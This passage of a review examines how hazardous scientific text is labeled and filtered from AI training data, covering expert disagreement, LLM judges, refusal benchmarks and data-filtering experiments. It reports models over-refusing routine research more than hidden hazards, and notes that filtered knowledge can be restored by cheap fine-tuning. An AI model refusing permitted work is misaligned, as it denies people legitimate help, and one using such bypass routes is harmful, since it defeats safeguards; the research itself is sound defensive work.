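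These estimates are very uncertain. With 2 votes out of 8, the 95% confidence interval for $p$ is about 3% to 65%, so the chance of a panel with no objector could be from under 1% to 85%.

Four projects are too few to estimate how often experts disagree about biology in general, let alone about ordinary web pages. Greene and colleagues chose projects that had raised concern in the past, and iGEM's rules had already excluded the most dangerous work, so most of the projects were probably borderline. The reviewers also worked alone and couldn't ask the project teams for more information, and some said they lacked details they needed. All of this probably made them disagree more than a real panel would. But the study counted only whether a reviewer endorsed a measure, which could hide differences in how strongly they felt.

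The reviewers judged whole projects, while a filter judges texts, which is a slightly different task. Borderline cases still matter for filtering, because clear cases are easy for almost any judge. None of these projects would have required a formal review under US policy, because they involved no listed agents, toxins or experimental outcomes. A filter based on the same lists could miss them too.

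### Proposed remedies

Greene and colleagues suggest giving reviewers more shared background, including how often such projects succeed, who might misuse them and what precautions cost. They also suggest defining terms more clearly. Experts and students may have disagreed about the psilocybin project because they differed on whether making an illegal drug counts as a dual-use risk. A labeling guide for training data would need to settle the same question.

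Reviewers should also explain what harm they have in mind and how it could happen. In a group, they should each form a view privately and share it before any discussion, which reduces the influence of whoever speaks first. Institutions could turn points of near-consensus into standing rules. For example, more than 80% of reviews of the psilocybin project recommended better biosecurity.

Some disagreement would remain, because people accept different amounts of risk. Greene and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sets a limit so conservative that the agency assumes virtually everyone would accept it. A developer could set the threshold for hazard labels the same way.

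The study tested little of this. Students rated each project before and after answering the guided questions, and their average ratings hardly changed, but averages don't show whether the students came to agree more with one another.

### Splitting harm into parts

*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested a related remedy, replacing one question about harm with two narrower ones. Three PhD candidates with relevant expertise rated answers to 173 high-risk scientific questions on how far somebody could act on them (executability) and how much they added to what is publicly available (net-new risk). They then gave each answer a single overall score for harm.

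Experts agreed less on the overall score (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.57) than on executability (0.81) or net-new risk (0.77). Li, Xiong and colleagues attribute this to experts weighing executability and net-new risk differently. One expert may worry more about detailed instructions for something minor, and another about a dangerous theory without practical details.

They combine the ratings with a formula:

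$$S = H \cdot R \cdot \frac{E + N}{8}$$

$H$ is the question's severity, rated from 1 to 5 mainly by a vote of three LLMs. $R$ is 0 if the model refused to answer and 1 if it didn't. $E$ and $N$ are the ratings for executability and net-new risk, each from 1 to 4. The combined score had an alpha of 0.83.

Some of that agreement comes from the formula itself, which multiplies every expert's ratings by the same severity. The formula also weights $E$ and $N$ equally by convention, so an answer with $E$ = 4 and $N$ = 1 gets the same score as one with $E$ = 1 and $N$ = 4, whether or not an expert would consider them equally harmful. Separate ratings are still useful because they let a developer see what the experts disagree about and choose the weights openly.

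Careful labeling is also slow. Each item took an average of 1.47 hours to annotate, about 180 times as long as a TREC-8 relevance judgment.

The same split helped LLM judges. For executability, the structured judge wrote a ten-item checklist from retrieved evidence and compared the answer with it, capping the rating if an essential item was missing. For net-new risk, it extracted up to ten technical claims and searched for public sources for each. The table gives weighted kappa, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge:

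| Rating | Between experts | Model asked directly, with experts | Structured judge, with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executability | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Net-new risk | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Combined score | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.77 |

On this evidence, a structured judge comes close to the level of agreement between experts, while a judge simply asked for a harm score falls far short of it. The plain judge ranked the answers better than it scored them. Its rank correlation with the experts' combined scores was 0.44, but its scores were off by an average of two points on a scale that goes up to five. Moving the cutoff might correct some of that error.

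Li, Xiong and colleagues also altered procedures so that they would no longer work. The structured judge's scores fell substantially, but ratings from judges that gave one overall score hardly changed, apparently because those judges were responding to the text's topic or how technical it sounded. Another automated method, StrongReject, gave much lower scores when the researchers added safety warnings without changing the harmful content.

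The experts were three PhD candidates who judged answers written by models, so the results may not carry over to long papers or web pages. The structured judge needs several model calls and web searches per text, so a developer could probably use it only to label the small set of texts that trains a cheaper classifier.

LLMs can do well on related tasks that depend on checkable facts. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, had models check the identity and purpose of customers ordering synthetic DNA. Checking a customer's affiliation doesn't require a view on how much risk is acceptable. The best model's flags were correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for people, though the sample was small (n = 41).

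### Refusals as hazard judgments

When a model refuses to answer a question, it or its provider's safety filter has in effect judged the question too dangerous. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about protein design. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

This range partly reflects company policy, since two developers may agree about a hazard and still choose different cutoffs. A model that refuses more often also doesn't necessarily judge risk better. Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J, the rate of correct refusals minus the rate of wrong ones, to measure how well each model separated the riskier prompts from the safer ones. Grok 4.20 scored highest on this measure but ranked only seventh by how often it refused.

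But a fixed rule determines which prompts count as "riskier" here. It labels a prompt dual-use if the target protein is a toxin or comes from an organism that is on a US list of regulated agents or requires the highest level of containment. The task is the same as in the safer prompts. By this rule, designing a molecule that binds to a snake toxin would be dual-use. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) includes such a task among its examples of routine research, because scientists do similar work to develop antivenom. Both labels are defensible, but a developer who deleted everything labeled dual-use would lose the antivenom research.

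Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it work as an agent on 61 routine tasks and 46 fictional ones that concealed a real hazard. Nearly all the combinations refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones, and most refusals came from the providers' filters before the model had examined the task. The routine tasks contained more alarming words, while the hazards were hidden in attached data.

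Refusal rates on the two sets were correlated at 0.91 across the 16 combinations. Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that the same surface wording triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation alone is weak evidence, because a stricter system would refuse more of everything even if it understood the hazards perfectly. The higher refusal rate for routine work is stronger evidence. Still, the hazardous tasks were built to get past a check of the wording, and the meaning of an ordinary web page is rarely hidden in a data file.

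### Repeated judgments by the same model

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, used an LLM to look for dual-use research on bioRxiv, where biologists post papers before peer review. They suggest that the same method could help select training data. It worked as follows:

1. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025.
2. A keyword search kept 2,361 of them (4.5%), and they took the 1,000 most recent.
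3. GPT-4.1 scored each paper from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine concerned DURC, three concerned potential pandemic pathogens and five concerned sensitive technical detail.
4. GPT-4.1 did this three times, with the criteria in a different order each time.
5. The researchers flagged a paper if its average score reached 3 on any criterion.

They flagged 232 papers, or 23.2%. If the same share held for all 2,361, they would have flagged about 550 papers, or 1% of the original collection.

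Krippendorff's alpha between the three runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.80, depending on the criterion. Researchers commonly require at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. Eight of the 17 criteria met the lower standard, and none quite reached the higher one. The criteria for technical detail had the lowest agreement, although they are closest to what makes a text useful to an attacker. The study scored only titles and abstracts, which usually leave out such detail.

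These figures measure how consistent GPT-4.1 is with itself, which is different from being correct. Write the score in run $r$ as

$$x_r = h + b + e_r$$

where $h$ is the correct score, $b$ is an error the model makes on this paper every time, and $e_r$ is an error that changes between runs. Averaging three runs reduces the variance of $e_r$ to a third if the errors are independent, but leaves $b$ untouched. Alpha can't detect $b$ either. A judge that gave 5 to every abstract containing the word "virus" and 0 to all others would have an alpha of 1. A low alpha is therefore a good reason to distrust a label, but a high one is not enough to trust it.

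Sharma and colleagues also ran gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, on papers selected by keyword. Its alphas covered a similar range, from 0.25 to 0.84, but its average score was 0.19, compared with 1.16 for GPT-4.1. Both models are fairly self-consistent, yet their averages differ so much that at least one of them must have a large constant error.

The study had no large-scale human validation to show which model was closer. It included two control groups of 500 papers each. Average scores were 0.020 for bioRxiv papers that the keyword search had rejected and 0.001 for papers from a general science server. GPT-4.1 can therefore recognize the subject area. Harmless papers about dangerous pathogens would be a harder test, but the controls contain few of them.

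Flagging a paper for a high score on any one criterion also lets small errors accumulate. If each of the 17 criteria wrongly flagged 1% of harmless papers, and these errors were independent, about 16% of harmless papers would be flagged.

Hazard decisions can also change when a provider updates its safeguards. Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models within weeks, using the same prompts and grading. On questions that models should refuse, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose by 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's fell by 15 and Grok 4.20's by 12. Only Claude Opus 4.8's stayed about the same. The study measured refusals rather than document labels, but a developer who labels a corpus through a commercial service over several weeks could face the same problem.

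### The effect of strictness

The definition of "dangerous" can matter more than how consistently anyone applies it. Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, filtered CORD-19, a collection of research papers on coronaviruses, with three keyword lists. The strictest list removed about 150 times as many records as the most permissive one. They also tested the three levels on 30 harmful and 30 safe prompts:

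| Level | CORD-19 records removed | Harmful prompts caught | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, precise list | 0.46% | 13 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Biosafety terms chosen by people | 20.87% | 18 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| All terms combined | 70.40% | 22 of 30 | 13 of 30 |

Moving from the middle level to the strictest caught four more harmful prompts and flagged eleven more safe ones. On CORD-19, the same change removed about half of the collection.

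The removal rates don't show which level is right, because the study had no hazard labels for the papers. CORD-19 is also an extreme case because nearly every paper in it is about a virus, so a broad list of virus-related terms will match most of them. All three lists would remove a much smaller share of a general web crawl, though most of the text removed would probably still be biomedical text like this. Keyword lists give the same result on every run, so the whole difference between 0.46% and 70.40% comes from the choice of terms.

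## Models trained on data filtered by automated labels

The most direct test of a set of labels is to filter training data with them, train a model on the rest and measure what the model knows. Two groups published such experiments in August 2025, and both reduced hazardous knowledge with little or no measured loss of general ability. But one filter probably removed about eight harmless documents for every relevant one. In the other experiment, adding the judge with the best test score to the filter did not help.

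### The Deep Ignorance pipeline

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model without biothreat proxy knowledge, the kind that WMDP's biology questions test. Language models did much of the labeling:

1. Llama 3.3 70B read 15,231 papers from WMDP's biology forget set and extracted scientific terms that were unlikely to appear in ordinary text.
2. Llama then looked at each term on its own and confirmed whether it was relevant to biological risk. The researchers also dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178.
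3. A program searched every training document for these terms and flagged those with two or more.
4. A small classifier, ModernBERT-Large, scored the flagged documents. It read long documents in chunks and rejected the whole document if any chunk scored above a cutoff.

The classifier was trained on 198,184 labeled documents. About 37% were original texts from WMDP's collections. Another 32% were texts from those collections that a smaller Llama model had rewritten as lectures, articles or exams, because WMDP's biology sets consist almost entirely of scientific papers. The remaining 30% were web pages that Llama 3.3 70B had labeled. It was instructed to count borderline texts as proxy knowledge and to favor that label for technical text about COVID.

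The cutoff was also strict. On a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier rejected any document with a score above 0.0105.

The main experiments by O'Brien and colleagues compared two filters, and only one of them used the classifier, in the final phase of training. Training had a long phase on web pages (pretraining) and a short final one on a mixture richer in scientific text (annealing). In both phases, the "strong" filter deleted everything the keyword search flagged. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining, but in annealing it kept flagged documents that the classifier cleared. Both filters therefore relied on the keyword search alone in pretraining, where it deleted 8.42% of the 410 million documents. In annealing, the strong filter removed 9.36% of documents and the weak filter removed 4.96%, so the classifier cleared almost half of the documents the keyword search had flagged.

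### How accurate the keyword search was

O'Brien and colleagues tested the keyword search on documents they had held back, first without the web pages that Llama had labeled and then with them:

| Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP texts and their rewrites | 58.28% | 98.02% |
| The same, plus web pages labeled by Llama | 44.02% | 98.21% |

The 98.21% recall doesn't measure how well the keyword search finds target web pages, because Llama labeled only pages that the search had already flagged. The test therefore contains no web page that the search missed. The published counts support this. The first test set has 9,782 target documents, and the search found 98.02% of them, or about 9,588. The second adds 1,027 web pages that Llama labeled as targets. If the search is credited with all of these, it found 10,615 of 10,809 documents, or 98.21%, so the small rise in recall comes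 entirely from pages that the search couldn't have missed.

The precision of 44.02% has the opposite problem. The search had also flagged all 6,637 harmless web pages in the test, so every one counts as a false positive, and the figure depends on how many such pages the researchers included. Targets make up 36% of the mixed test set, so a filter that flagged everything would have a precision of 36%, only about 8 points lower.

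Llama chose the keywords and also labeled a quarter of the mixed test set, so the test can't reveal mistakes that the filter and those labels share. Only a third of the test documents are original texts from the WMDP collections.

The WMDP part is a fairer test of recall because the researchers didn't extract keywords from the test papers. But the test papers come from the same collection as the papers that supplied the keywords. A forum post that describes a technique in everyday words might contain none of the keywords.

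### The base rate

Nobody knows what share of the pretraining documents contained proxy knowledge. But the share that the filter removed puts a limit on its precision. If $\pi$ is the share of all documents that are targets, $r$ is the filter's recall and $q$ is the share of documents it removes, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{q} \le \frac{\pi}{q}$$

Suppose 0.5% of the documents were true targets. Even if the keyword search caught all of them, at most 0.5 / 8.42, or about 6%, of the removed documents would be targets. The table gives the limit for other shares:

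| Documents that are targets | Highest possible precision | Harmless documents removed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 34.1 million |
| 0.5% | 5.9% | 32.5 million |
| 1% | 11.9% | 30.4 million |

For the test set's precision of 44% to hold on the real data, almost 4% of all the documents would have to be targets.

Llama labeled 8,538 of the 74,865 flagged web pages it read (11.4%) as proxy knowledge. If these pages are typical of what the search flagged, then roughly 31 million of the 34.5 million removed documents were harmless. The number of harmless documents could be higher, because Llama was instructed to count borderline texts as targets.

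The keyword search flagged about 69% of the harmless documents in the mixed test set, many of which were biology papers, but only about 8% of the harmless documents in the web pretraining data. Precision on the pretraining data was still low because harmless documents far outnumbered targets.

O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure the filters' accuracy on the real training data, since that would have required labeling a lot of it, but they say the false positive rates are probably high. They published a few random documents that the weak filter had removed from the annealing data. These include a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament that COVID cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting source code. Both the keywords and the classifier had flagged each of them. They also suspect that the classifier handled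 translation exercises poorly, since it was trained only on English text.

### What the filtered models knew

Despite all these mistakes, the filters worked well by the study's own measures. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each and tried every combination of the two filters. O'Brien and colleagues give these averages over two versions of the WMDP biology questions and over four tests of general ability:

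| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP biology | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 31.0% | 56.2% |

Random guessing scores 25% on the biology questions. The model trained without a filter scored 14.7 points above that, and the model trained with the keyword filter scored 4.9 points above it, so the filter removed about two thirds of the measured knowledge. Letting the classifier restore documents that the keyword filter had removed raised the biology score by about one point at most, which might be chance. This suggests that a developer could keep many harmless documents without bringing back much of the filtered knowledge. Experiments that deliberately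 add label errors test this more directly.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that the filters' recall must have been high enough, since WMDP scores fell close to chance. This is reasonable for the knowledge WMDP tests, but the filter's keywords came from the papers behind WMDP's questions. The filter was in effect fitted to the test, so a low score is weaker evidence about dangerous knowledge that WMDP doesn't cover.

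The harm from false positives is also hard to see in these results. The general tests cover commonsense reasoning, predicting the last word of a passage and a broad range of exam subjects, so their scores would barely change if a model lost some harmless virology. The researchers' separate measure of harmless biology left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with WMDP. That was a sensible way to avoid counting proxy knowledge as harmless, but wrongly deleting documents would do the most damage in those subjects.

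Filtering may work better for knowledge than for behavior. O'Brien and colleagues also tested two models from another research group, one of which was trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. That filter made it only slightly harder to fine-tune the model into complying with harmful requests, and it made the model much easier to mislead with a few examples in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs particular documents to learn precise scientific facts but can learn a tendency to comply from almost any text. If so, even filtering with perfect labels would do little to remove harmful behavior.

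### Teaching the knowledge back

A filter that misses many relevant documents might leave a model with partial knowledge that a little extra training could restore. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on WMDP's biology forget set, which contains the kind of text the filter was meant to exclude. They report that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens. Existing safeguards that developers apply after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner.

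Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly restored the biology knowledge of models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a forget set. The same fine-tuning didn't change the filtered models' biology scores. This is probably because circuit breaking hides knowledge that is still in the model, while the filtered models had never learned most of it. The result is better evidence that the filter had good recall than the low WMDP scores alone.

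Training for 10,000 steps is cheap, though. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) estimates that one such run would cost about $50 in computing time, and that undoing the filter would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues agree that the amount of training is not very large. They think an attacker would have more trouble obtaining good data, because WMDP was expensive to make and a collection of truly dangerous texts would need even more expertise.

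That argument implies that a developer who labels hazardous documents accurately also produces the data an attacker would need to undo the filter. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues didn't release the documents they had removed.

The filter also did not stop models from using information in the prompt. When the prompt included a passage with the answer, the filtered models did well on biology questions they otherwise failed. A developer whose model can search the web would need other safeguards, however good the labels were.

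### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six classifiers, which fall into five types:

| Type | How it scores a document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model learns from labeled harmful and harmless text | Moderate |
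| Prompted judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet applies a written description of harmful content | High |
| Loss comparison | A model specialized in harmful text predicts the document, and a much better prediction than the ordinary model's counts as a sign of harm | High |
| FastText | A simple classifier learns from words and word pairs | Very low |
| Name matching | A program counts names from a list of sensitive terms | Lowest |

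Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents for testing the labeling methods, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version of it trained to be helpful without refusing answered WMDP questions. They labeled the MMLU answers harmless and the WMDP answers harmful. The prompted judge did best, with an F1 of 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. They left name matching out of this comparison because it was meant to catch only some kinds of harm.

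Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much. The fine-tuned classifier scanned the corpus instead, and Chen and colleagues tried three filters based on it. They trained models from scratch on the filtered data and compared them with models trained on the same number of unfiltered examples:

| Filter | Effect on WMDP accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | Reduced it |
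| Fine-tuned classifier plus name matching | Reduced it, but with no consistent advantage over the classifier alone |
| Fine-tuned classifier, then prompted judge | Didn't reduce it, and raised it slightly |

They chose the fine-tuned classifier alone. At the cutoff they selected, filtering with it lowered the model's accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering reduced the model's advantage over guessing by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Each accuracy has a margin of error of 0.4 points. If that is one standard error, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 22% to 44%.

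Scores on the tests of harmless ability did not fall significantly at that cutoff, including in chemistry and biology, where the researchers expected an aggressive filter to do the most damage. Results in mathematics were noisier, and at other cutoffs the filter sometimes raised scores and sometimes lowered them.

The keyword filter used by O'Brien and colleagues removed about twice as large a share of the measured knowledge. The comparison is loose because they targeted only biology, built their keywords from WMDP's own papers, and trained models that knew more of the answers to begin with.

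### Why the best judge didn't help

Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents differed too much from the synthetic ones on which the judge had done well. They add that harm may be too nuanced to define in a simple prompt, whereas a classifier can learn the definition from labeled examples.

Such a shift is plausible. Every synthetic document was a model's answer to a single exam question, so it probably stuck to one subject, whereas a web page may mention a dangerous technique in passing or deep in a long review. A similar shift occurred when O'Brien's classifier moved from scientific papers to text about basketball and oil prices. The synthetic documents also came from the same family of models as the judge, which may have made them unusually easy for it to classify.

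The difference between F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.94 is small, and a test on which both classifiers score this high is probably too easy to show which is better. But noise in the F1 scores can't explain why the prompted judge cancelled the whole effect of the fine-tuned classifier.

Nor can the ordinary cost of a second step. If the judge reviewed only documents that the classifier had flagged, it could restore documents to the training data but couldn't remove any more. Suppose each had a recall of 95% and their errors were independent. Together they would still catch 0.95 × 0.95, or 90%, of the harmful documents, so most of the reduction should have survived. The judge must have cleared a large share of the documents that taught the model to answer WMDP questions. (The slight increase in accuracy could just be chance, given the margins of error.)

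Another possibility is that the judge was often right. WMDP tests proxy knowledge, which a model can learn from an ordinary virology paper that no expert would call dangerous. A judge looking for weapons information might correctly clear such papers, so filtering would leave WMDP scores unchanged. In the synthetic test, the same facts appeared as direct answers to questions about hazards, which would have made them easier to recognize as harmful. If so, the judge's prompt described a narrower target than WMDP measures, and a developer would need to decide which target it wanted before looking for a better judge.

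The published evidence isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Chen and colleagues read samples of the flagged text and found that the samples matched what the team wanted to remove. That supports the classifier's precision but doesn't show what the judge wrongly cleared. Expert labels for the documents on which the classifier and the judge disagreed would help most.

Whatever the cause, ranking the two classifiers by F1 score didn't predict which filter would work. Voorhees's finding that rankings of search systems usually hold when the assessor changes is no reason to expect rankings of classifiers to hold when the documents change from synthetic to real.

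### Biology models filtered by species

Models trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of text offer a rough test of whether wrong labels are the main weakness of filtering. If they are, filtering should work much better for these models, because the labels are nearly unambiguous. Developers exclude viruses by species, using databases that record which organism each sequence comes from, so nobody has to judge whether a passage of text is dangerous. But a species label, like a list of regulated organisms, identifies only the topic.

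The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval to find out how easily the model could regain what it had missed. They fine-tuned it on some viruses and measured how well it predicted the sequences of related viruses that they had held out:

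- When they held out one species, the model needed only 50 steps, less than an hour on one graphics processor. It then predicted the missing species about as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training data.
- When they held out a whole genus, a broader group, recovery was much harder. In one family of viruses, 1,000 steps reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts, by about 20%. In another family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

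A filter that removes one species but leaves its close relatives is therefore easy to undo. The same may be true of a text filter that removes one paper on a method but leaves ten similar ones, though nobody has shown that the two cases are alike.

In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson also found useful signals in Evo 2 without any fine-tuning. A linear model using Evo 2's internal activations predicted the effects of mutations about as well as one using an unfiltered protein model. The linear model was trained on 5,600 measured mutations, so some of its knowledge came from that data. Its predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with laboratory measurements, which the researchers consider far too low for reliable misuse.

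Evo 2 has no unfiltered version to compare against, so these results can't show how much the filter had removed. Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison by training ESM-2 protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size. Filtering lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.07 at 650 million parameters and by 0.12 at 3 billion.

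Maiwald and colleagues also varied how much they removed. These are the results at 650 million parameters, where a larger increase in loss means worse predictions for viral proteins:

| What the filter removed | Share of the data | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins from viruses that infect humans | 0.11% | 0.102 |
| All viral proteins and their close relatives | 4.8% | 0.161 |

The broad filter removed about 42 times as many entries as the precise filter but had only 1.6 times the effect. One family of viruses accounts for much of the effect, so the ratio could be quite different for another target. The broad filter's advantage also grew in larger models.

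Although the labels were precise, fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance, at a cost of at most about $80 even for the largest model. The estimate excludes the work of collecting the sequences, but most of them are public. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and tested how well it predicts, which doesn't directly measure whether it could help anyone cause harm.

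Better labels can reduce how many harmless documents a filter deletes and how many harmful ones it misses, but they can't stop someone who has the model's weights and the removed data from training the model on that data.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI applied data filtering to a model meant for wide public use. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking material from the training data before releasing the model's weights. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (AsiaOne, 2026) links the decision to growing fears that increasingly autonomous AI could make hacking much more common.

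Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that use security flaws) and deliberately reduced it. But the company described this in a launch post, not a technical report. It had not yet published the weights, so nobody outside the company could check its figures at the time.

Even if Moonshot's labels were good, removing the material may have had a limited effect. Maier explains that the model has the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and differs mainly in its later training. If the company removed material only from that later stage, the model would have kept whatever the base had already learned about hacking. General coding skill probably matters too. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises major advances in coding, and much of the ability to find and fix bugs also helps a model exploit them. Even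 perfect labels for texts about cyberattacks would leave that ability in place, because the model can learn it from ordinary software.

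## Experiments that vary the errors in the labels

Some researchers deliberately add errors to the labels, train a model with each version and compare the results, because training on data filtered with only one set of labels isn't enough to tell what better or worse labels would have done. Even a small rise in the error rate makes data filtering much less effective. Unlearning seems less affected by errors, but most of the knowledge it appears to remove comes back after a little more training.

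### Medical knowledge as a stand-in

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models while preserving knowledge of related subjects such as biology. Most medical knowledge is harmless, but targeting it let them measure the effects of filtering in models too small to acquire dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

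The researchers compared two kinds of filter. A document filter deletes every page it flags. A token filter acts on words or pieces of words, so the model still learns from the rest of the page. Removal, the stronger version of the token filter, replaces each medical token with a placeholder. Loss masking, the weaker version, lets the model read the medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them.

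Nobody had a large set of token labels, so Rathi and Radford made one with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognizable subject:

1. Claude 3.5 Haiku described each feature of Google's Gemma 2 9B model, and Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the medical ones. After dropping features with unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600.
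2. A program labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features.
3. The program extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until nothing changed. The aim was to label whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", and not only the medical noun.
4. The researchers trained a small classifier on 8.2 million of these tokens and used it to label the pretraining data.

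For the document filter, Claude Sonnet 4 labeled 128,000 documents, and a second classifier learned from those labels.

On held-out web pages, the token classifier had an F1 of 0.894 and the document classifier had an F1 of 0.941. These scores don't show that the document classifier is better, because the token classifier was scored against the autoencoder's labels and the document classifier against Claude's. Both sets of labels came from models, not people.

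A correct document label can still be a poor guide to what to delete. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in them were medical by the autoencoder's labels. Many of the documents it kept also contained medical tokens, since only about 23% of all documents had none.

Rathi and Radford measured each filter's effect as a slowdown in learning. They took the filtered model's loss on medical text (a measure of how badly it predicts the text) and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

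$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{computation used to train the filtered model}}{\text{computation an unfiltered model needs for the same loss}}$$

For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000 times with token removal and about 30 times with document filtering. The 7,000 figure probably involves some extrapolation, because computation grows with the square of model size in this kind of training, so the largest model used only about 900 times as much as the smallest.

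The gap between token and document filtering was narrower on two multiple-choice medical exams, where both brought the models' scores close to chance. When the models had to write their own answers to health questions, token filtering again reduced performance much more than document filtering. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on more distant subjects. In models with 521 million parameters, it also lowered biology scores less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge.

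### Random label flips

To find out how much errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped a random share of the token classifier's labels, from medical to harmless or the reverse, and trained new models of up to 521 million parameters. The classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. If $r$ is the share of labels flipped, the total error rate is

$$0.11(1-r) + 0.89r = 0.11 + 0.78r$$

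At first, each small increase in the share of flipped labels made the filter much less effective, but once that share was high, flipping more labels made little difference.

A likely reason is that the model learns from the medical tokens that the filter misses, and flipping labels increases the number of missed tokens by a larger proportion when the filter misses few to begin with. If a filter misses 11% of medical tokens, flipping 5% of its labels raises this to about 15%, so the model sees over a third more medical text. If the filter already misses 41%, the same flips raise this to only about 42%.

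No label set in the experiment had an error rate below 11%. If the pattern continues, a developer with good labels could still gain a lot from better ones, while one with very bad labels would gain little from a small improvement.

Rathi and Radford also compared several real classifiers, each set to remove 20% of tokens, and those with better test scores made better filters. At Anthropic, by contrast, the judge with the best test score cancelled a filter's effect. But that judge was tested on synthetic documents, whereas Rathi and Radford's test pages came from the same collection as their training data.

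Good labels also have to be ready early in training. When Rathi and Radford left the first 40% of training unfiltered, filtering was about ten times less effective.

### A lower threshold

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold, so that the filter removes anything with a small probability of being medical or higher. This raises recall and lowers precision. Rathi and Radford found that these filters can work well if the developer can also train a larger model.

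An invented example shows why. Suppose 10% of tokens are medical:

| Threshold | Medical tokens caught | Harmless tokens removed | Medical tokens left, as a share of all data | Harmless tokens left, as a share of all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89% | 2% | 1.1% | 88.2% |
| Low | 99% | 40% | 0.1% | 54.0% |

The lower threshold cuts the remaining medical text by a factor of 11 but the harmless text by less than half. A large enough model can still learn most harmless subjects from what is left.

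In the experiments, though, the more aggressive filters also made the models worse at predicting non-medical text. The non-medical text that the filters removed is unlikely to be a random sample, because a classifier for medical text will give its next-highest scores to biology and similar subjects. A developer who already trains on all the good biology text available can't replace what the filter removes. The very low threshold that O'Brien and colleagues chose carries the same risk.

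### Learning from weak labels

Rathi and Radford then tested whether a classifier can become more accurate than the labels it learns from. They trained a weak classifier on top of a language model with 13 million parameters and used it to label new text. They then used those labels to train a stronger classifier on top of a model with 224 million parameters. The stronger classifier was more accurate than the weak one on tokens but consistently less accurate on documents.

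The number of labels may explain the difference. The full training set had 8.2 million labeled tokens and 128,000 labeled documents, or 64 token labels for every document label. If the weak classifier mislabels a word in one sentence, it may label the same word correctly in many others, and the stronger classifier can learn the general pattern. Each document gets only one label, even though it may cover several subjects, so there are fewer labels across which errors can average out.

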